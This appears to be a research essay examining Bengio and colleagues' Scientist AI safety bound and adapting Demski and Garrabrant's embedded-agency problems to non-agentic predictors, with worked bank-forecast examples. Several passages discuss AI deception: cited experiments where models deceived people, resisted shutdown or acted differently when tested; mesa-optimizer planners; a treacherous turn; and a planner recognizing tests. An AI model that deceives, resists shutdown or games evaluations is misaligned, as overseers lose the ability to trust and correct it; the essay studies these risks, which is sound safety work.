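$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band, under the distribution of predictors before training. At any step of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most *C*_bad times its value before training, and therefore at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these fractions, so it has the same upper bound.

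In a made-up example with three loss bands, dangerous predictors initially make up 2 in a million of the high-loss band, 5 in a million of the middle band and 1 in a million of the low-loss band. *R*_shell is then 5 in a million. If training multiplies these fractions by at most 40, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. If training could multiply them by 200,000, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

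The argument depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R*_shell to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 mistakes.

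The theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes often share a cause. If one predictor in a million underestimated the dangers of flattery in general, it might misjudge most of the 10,000 turns. The dangerous fraction would then be about one in a million. A mesa-optimizer would be another shared cause.

Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric argument that treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with about as many dimensions as there are queries. Suppose the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those 100 dimensions, and the chance that at least 10% does is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The chance would remain negligible even if training multiplied it by 10⁴³. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the chance can stop being negligible if the harmful errors lie in directions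 where predictors vary widely with little effect on their loss. A general tendency to underestimate flattery might be such a direction.

Randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so nobody could measure what fraction of networks in the low-loss band are dangerous by sampling random initializations. The mesa-optimizer argument is largely about this band. If the networks that predict best tend to be planners with goals of their own, dangerous predictors could be common there even if they are rare elsewhere.

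Consequence-invariant training is the main reason to expect *C*_bad to be small, because no part of the training signal rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. Predictors in the same band have about the same loss, so training wouldn't favour a planner within a band for its accuracy. It might favour planners if gradient descent found them more easily. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the information available to training, such as gradient size, can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors within a band. If it can, *C*_bad may be large.

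Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute a claim that they are rare but couldn't prove it. Readers who doubt the premise about *C*_bad can use a weaker result, that the system becomes safe as the predictor approaches the exact posterior. This result assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact posterior, and it doesn't guarantee safety earlier in training. Both results measure danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so neither would reveal the harm from a malign prior.

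### Evidence from trained systems

Bengio and colleagues don't test these premises experimentally, but they cite experiments from 2024 to 2026 in which language models deceived people, resisted being shut down or behaved differently when they recognized a test. Those experiments mostly used models that developers had trained further after next-word prediction, often by rewarding responses that people preferred. The results show that trained networks can behave as though they had goals, but not that prediction alone produces the goals. Testing models trained only on next-word prediction wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that imitates human text may reproduce the goals of the people who wrote it.

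A more direct experiment would train many networks, from different random starting points, on the same fixed, contextualized records. A comparison group would get the same training plus a reward for the effects of its answers. Researchers could then ask questions whose true answers don't depend on how people respond to the networks' answers, and vary that response, as in the bridge example. If the estimates of the networks trained only on records shifted towards a particular outcome, that would be evidence that prediction alone had produced a goal. The absence of a shift wouldn't rule out a goal, because a skilled planner might have recognized the test. Researchers would therefore also have to examine the networks' internal workings.

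## A problem list written for predictors

Demski and Garrabrant were writing about agents, so their list mixes problems that any reasoner inside the world would face with problems that only one with a goal would face. Bengio and colleagues discuss the difficulties of embeddedness one at a time, as they arise in their formalism, and Meulemans and colleagues list requirements for agents that act to earn rewards. The five problems below are a proposed list for predictors, not an established classification. The list starts from what happens to each of Demski and Garrabrant's problems when the goal is removed.

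| Original problem | Item | Verdict | What a predictor faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Counterfactuals | Restated | Estimating what would follow from answers the system won't release |
| Decision theory | Newcomblike problems | Restated | Copies of one forecaster answering the same question |
| Decision theory | Reasoning about other agents | Unchanged | Inferring other people's policies |
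| Decision theory | Extortion | Needs a goal | Nothing, though threats can work on the guardrail |
| Decision theory | Coordination | Needs a goal | Nothing, since predictors have nothing to bargain over |
| Decision theory | Logical updatelessness | Needs a goal | Nothing, since no policy serves it better than another |
| World-models | Realizability | Unchanged | Hypotheses that may all be wrong |
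| World-models | Logical uncertainty | Unchanged | Not knowing what its own data imply |
| World-models | High-level and multi-level models | Unchanged | Contradictions between levels of description |
| World-models | Naturalized induction | Unchanged | A world-model that has to include the predictor |
| World-models | Anthropic reasoning | Unchanged | Uncertainty about how many copies of it exist |
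| World-models | Ontological crises | Restated | Questions that lose their meaning |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection and tiling | Restated | Trust in a later version's probabilities |
| Robust delegation | Goodhart's law | Restated | Users who act on the most attractive estimate |
| Robust delegation | Value loading | Restated | Making answers refer to the truth |
| Robust delegation | Informed oversight | Unchanged | Users who can't check its answers |
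| Robust delegation | Corrigibility | Needs a goal | Nothing, since it has no reason to resist modification |
| Subsystem alignment | Benign induction | Unchanged | Agents among its hypotheses |
| Subsystem alignment | Benign optimization and mesa-optimizers | Unchanged | A planner that training happens to find |
| Subsystem alignment | Transparency | Unchanged | A good record that proves little about its workings |
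| Subsystem alignment | Robustness to relative scale | Restated | A stronger agent in the scaffold that exploits its errors |
| Subsystem alignment | Subgoals | Needs a goal | Nothing, since it has no overall goal to divide |

Ten of these 22 items apply to predictors unchanged, seven apply once restated, and five apply only to agents with goals. The counts depend on how one groups the items, but three of the five that require goals come from decision theory and none comes from embedded world-models.

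The old headings are a poor fit for the 17 remaining problems. They describe an agent's tasks, such as choosing an action or handing a goal to a successor, and have no obvious place for problems that arise because people ask a system questions and read its answers.

### Three criteria

A problem belongs on the new list if we can state it without assuming the predictor prefers some outcomes to others, if it would disappear for a predictor outside the world, and if it isn't just a case of another problem on the list.

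The first condition removes the five items that need a goal. It applies only to the predictor, so a problem may still involve what users want, as Goodhart's law does.

To apply the second condition, imagine a forecaster in Alexei's position that receives the records through a fixed channel, has unlimited memory and computing power, and gives answers that nobody in the world hears. If only three patients have ever taken a drug, this forecaster can't say much about the side effects either, so scarce data is a problem of prediction in general. So is making answers refer to the truth, although the table lists it as a survivor. A forecaster outside the world could also learn to call water "clean" whenever the inspectors would. This may be the most serious problem the condition excludes.

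The malign prior stays on the list, even though Solomonoff's predictor reasons as if it were outside the world, because a civilization inside one of its hypotheses would gain from manipulating its predictions only if someone in our world acted on them.

The new problems meet the third condition if a complete solution to one wouldn't also solve another. They don't have to be unrelated, since Demski and Garrabrant's own four problems overlap heavily.

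### Five problems

The first problem is *answers that change what they predict*. It comes from decision theory and from the part of embedded world-models that deals with self-reference, where Demski and Garrabrant observe that different maps create different worlds. Their agent has to decide what to do, whereas a forecasting system has to decide what to say when several answers would come true, or when none would. The new list adds the question of who should make that choice. More computing power wouldn't solve this problem, as the central bank example shows, where no forecast is correct.

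*The predictor's place in its own model and data* comes from naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere" for hypotheses that describe the world as if from outside, which they call perhaps a strange way for an embedded reasoner to think. A predictor has to identify itself as one of the causes of events. It also has to identify itself as one of the sources of its records, since journalists may have repeated its earlier answers. This second requirement is an addition to the original list. It doesn't depend on the first problem, because ten articles that repeat a forecast about a medicine can mislead the predictor's next version even if the forecast has no effect on the medicine.

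The third problem, *being smaller than the world*, brings together realizability, logical uncertainty, high-level models and ontological crises. An agent can sometimes choose well with a poor model. A driver who thinks two routes take 30 and 35 minutes will pick the faster one even if they take 20 and 40. The same errors matter in a predictor, because people want the estimates themselves. A predictor also has to convey what kind of uncertainty it has. Bengio and colleagues define a classifier that returns "True" for probabilities near 1, "False" for those near 0, and "Unknown" for everything in between. "Unknown" could mean that the evidence is balanced, that the predictor couldn't finish the calculation, or that the question has no definite answer. A user might respond by collecting more data, buying more computing power or asking a different question, respectively.

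*Trust across versions and users* comes from robust delegation. It is the hardest of the five to defend under the third condition. A reasoner that knew everything its beliefs implied would have no trouble trusting a successor with the same records, so distrust between versions seems to result from the reasoner being small. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar connection. Bayesian updating is the main way we know to keep a reasoner's conclusions at different times from working against each other, and embedded reasoners can't fully carry it out.

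But trust also involves the user. If engineers gave the predictor a computer a thousand times larger, its own limits would matter less, while the people relying on it could check even fewer of its conclusions. Solving the third problem would therefore leave much of this one unsolved.

The last problem is *goals arising inside*, from subsystem alignment. An agent that builds houses can use a part that cares about stairs, as long as the part cares about them in the context of houses. In a predictor, any such goal is a fault, so developers don't have to work out how the parts' goals should serve the goal of the whole. Demski and Garrabrant consider the simpler policy of using only parts that aren't agents, but object that a powerful optimizer would have an incentive to become an agent anyway. For a predictor, this worry applies to the entire system. The new list also includes selection outside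 training, such as when customers move to whichever forecaster has made its own predictions come true.

The two groups also treat the most important questions differently. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a treacherous turn would come at the moments that matter most. They doubt that telling the system which moments those are would prevent it, and suggest that we should hope the system can't work this out. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum share of its weight to the queries that the guardrail uses to estimate harm. That should make the predictor more accurate where errors would do the most harm, but if a planner did arise, the same emphasis could help it learn which questions matter.

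### What a question reveals

People don't choose their questions at random, so a question can be evidence about its own answer. Take 10,000 banks, of which 1% will fail this year. Users ask about half of the banks that will fail, perhaps because they have heard rumours, and about 2% of the sound ones. They therefore ask about 50 failing banks and 198 sound ones. The probability that a bank will fail, given that somebody has asked about it, is

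$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{asked})=\frac{0.5\times 0.01}{0.5\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.99}\approx 0.20.$$

Suppose the predictor has no other information about any particular bank. If it ignores the fact that someone asked, it will answer 1% each time, but a fifth of the banks it is asked about will fail. Its logarithmic score will be about 0.6 bits per question worse than if it had answered 20%.

The posterior that Bengio and colleagues use as their training target depends on the prior, the records and the context stated in the query. None of these automatically includes the fact that a user asked. In arguing for accuracy, they consider which queries people are likely to make, but only to require that the predictor come close to the posterior on those queries. A predictor could therefore match the posterior exactly and still be badly calibrated on the questions people ask. Its answer of 1% would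 be correct for a bank we knew nothing about, not even whether anybody had asked about it.

This seems a good reason to use the evidence, but the person asking often already has it. Suppose a depositor asks because she has seen a queue outside the bank, and queues are 25 times as common at failing banks as at sound ones. The queue should raise her probability from 1% to 20%. If the predictor answers 20% because she asked, and she then adjusts it for the queue, she reaches about 86%. She has counted the queue twice, as the second version of a predictor might count the ten journalists' articles as new evidence.

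Using the question as evidence would also invite manipulation. A rival could damage a sound bank by asking about it and publicizing the answer. If rivals did this so often that half of all sound banks were asked about, the same share as for failing banks, a question would no longer be evidence of failure. The answer should then return to 1%, but a predictor trained on older records would still answer 20%. Repeated questions cause a similar problem, since a user who asks the same thing ten times hasn't supplied ten pieces of evidence.

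The predictor can't learn how much a question reveals just from answering queries in training, because developers choose those queries. It would need records of what users asked and what happened afterwards. The Scientist AI language can express such records, since a user's question is a communication act with a source and a date. The scaffold could then query the predictor twice, once without mentioning the user's question in the context and once mentioning it. It could release both answers, 1% without the question and 20% with it. The depositor should start from 1% and update on what she saw. A bank supervisor who knows only that somebody asked should use 20%.

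This evidence is more useful to the guardrail. Asking what dose of a medicine is fatal doesn't change the answer, but it may reveal something about the person's intentions. Bengio and colleagues allow the context for the guardrail's estimates to include earlier queries, so the guardrail can take account of patterns across them even though the predictor itself keeps no memory.

Demski and Garrabrant come closest to this in their card game, where Bob has to infer something from Alice's decision to hide her card. They don't list questions as a separate difficulty, perhaps because their agents receive observations from an environment instead of requests from users. The problem belongs with those about the predictor's place in its own model and data, and a forecaster that nobody could ask questions wouldn't have it.

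### Predictors that read each other

Suppose one predictor forecasts the chance of a run on North Bank and another forecasts the chance of a run on South Bank. North's depositors panic if South looks weak, so the chance of a run on North is 0.9 if the forecast for South is at least 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. The central bank fears losing both banks at once, so it guarantees South's deposits only if the forecast for North is at least 0.5. The chance of a run on South is 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.9 without it.

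Neither forecast affects its own bank directly, so each predictor has exactly one correct answer once the other has published. Since the true chances can only be 0.1 or 0.9, there are four pairs of forecasts to check.

| Forecast for North | Forecast for South | True chance for North | True chance for South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
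| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In every row, one forecast is wrong. Publishing in turn doesn't help, because the second forecast makes the first one wrong. Having one company make both forecasts wouldn't help either. If depositors treat silence about South as a low forecast, South's predictor can restore consistency by refusing to answer. North's predictor can then correctly announce 0.1, but nobody warns South's depositors that a run is 90% likely.

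As with a single forecaster, the trouble comes from the jumps at 0.5. If both chances vary continuously with the forecasts, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one pair of forecasts that are both correct, but the predictors may not find it. Suppose the chance for North equals the forecast for South, and the chance for South equals 1 minus the forecast for North. The only consistent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. If North's predictor starts at 0.9 and the two predictors then take turns correcting their forecasts, starting with South's, the forecasts for North alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

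There may also be more than one consistent pair of forecasts. Suppose instead that each bank's depositors run with probability 0.9 if the other bank looks like a safe place for their money, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.9 for North and 0.1 for South are then consistent, and so is the reverse. If each scaffold is written to choose the forecast with less risk for its own bank, both release 0.1. Each bank then looks safe to the other's depositors, and both face a 90% chance of a run. The people who wrote the two scaffolds have a coordination problem, even though the predictors had nothing to bargain over.

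Interaction also changes the problem of realizability. Demski and Garrabrant note that for one learner, the realizability assumption may be false but is usually consistent. When several players model one another, it can be inconsistent. If two players each try to predict the other by running its program, neither program finishes. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with oracles that no real computer could implement.

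Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave interacting predictors to future work. Even within one system, many releases that are acceptable separately could add up to a large risk. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but two companies would have no shared budget to divide. If each company releases an answer that raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.6, and each guardrail has a threshold of 1, neither guardrail blocks the answer. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 1.2, raising the probability of harm from 1% to about 3.2%.

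### Other ways to divide the subject

A rival proposal is that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to abstraction, which means discarding information while still being able to answer certain questions. For example, a sailor can use a tide table to find out when the harbour will be deep enough, even though the table leaves out almost everything else about the sea. On this view, a theory of embedded reasoners should first explain which questions a small model can answer reliably and how to translate a question into the model's terms. Decision theory then needs causal models in which a reasoner can recognize its own outputs. Self-improvement needs models of the process that makes models, and subsystem alignment needs a way to recognize other model-makers in the world.

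This proposal suits predictors well because it defines a good model by the questions the model can answer, without referring to a goal. It would unify most of the problems that come from a predictor being smaller than the world. Its supporters also expect a theory of ordinary abstraction to suggest the right rules for models that affect what they describe.

That last step is doubtful. In the central bank example, no forecast is correct, even though the example involves only a forecast and the chance of a run, and nobody has discarded any relevant information. The reflective oracle's half-and-half answer there doesn't represent ignorance about the bank, and a theory of discarded information might not explain such probabilities. Abstraction could also help people recognize a planner inside a trained network, but it wouldn't stop training from producing one.

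In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues set out conditions that a theory of embedded agents should meet, instead of a list of difficulties. There are five for a single agent. The theory must consider every computable policy, every computable environment and every computable universe. Combining any policy it considers with any environment it considers must produce a universe that it also considers. Finally, the policies it considers must include that of an ideal embedded agent that reasons about all these universes. Joint AIXI fails this last condition.

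A second set of six conditions applies to several agents. It adds the requirement that fixing the policies of some agents must leave an environment that the theory covers for the others. This framework can also represent exact copies, using a prior that puts almost all its weight on universes where both players follow the same policy.

Unlike a list of problems, conditions like these can be proved to hold for a theory, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that their theory satisfies them. A version for predictors would replace policies with rules for answering questions and drop the rewards. It would require the predictor to be able to represent the world produced by any answering rule under consideration in any surroundings under consideration. This would make precise much of the second and third problems and part of what happens when predictors read each other.

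The list wouldn't cover everything. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions leave out parts of embedded agency, such as policies that the agent or its environment modifies. The conditions also concern an ideal reasoner that somebody has defined, whereas developers find a real predictor through training, which might give it unwanted goals. When each of two answers would come true if released, releasing either could satisfy the conditions, so they don't determine which one to release.

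### Whether predictors need a separate list

A list for predictors may be of little use if people rarely deploy predictors on their own. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to be useful for forecasting and scientific work, but also as a guardrail inside agents. Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents is another reason to expect that predictors will be built into agents. Once a planner uses the predictor, the complete system has to choose actions, respond to threats and pass its goals to successors, so all of the original list applies, including the five items that need a goal.

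Another objection starts from Demski and Garrabrant's worry that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts. A list organized around one kind of component could preserve that mistake. The line between predictor and scaffold is a clean boundary with fixed inputs and outputs, which embedded systems are supposed to lack. For example, a user may learn something from how unusually long the system takes to answer some questions, although the delay is not a defined output of either the predictor or the scaffold.

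These objections are good reasons to keep the original list, but a separate list for predictors still helps engineers find which part of a system to repair. For example, when the bank's owner used a threat to make the guardrail withhold a forecast, the predictor had correctly estimated that publication would raise the risk. Engineers who blamed the predictor might retrain it to ignore threats, which would make its estimates less accurate. Any fault lies in the rule that turns an estimate of harm into a refusal, and engineers need the theory of extortion from the original list to improve that rule.

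The new problems also remain when a predictor becomes part of an agent. A planner that queries its predictor only about promising options may treat the predictions as if it had chosen those queries at random. Two planners that rely on different predictors can disrupt each other's forecasts, as the two bank forecasters did.

How many of the original problems apply to a system depends on its scaffold. A scaffold that only releases or withholds a predictor's answers needs a policy on threats and on what withholding an answer reveals, but it doesn't build successors. A scaffold that makes long-term plans and rewrites its own code has every problem Demski and Garrabrant describe, in addition to those of the predictor it consults.
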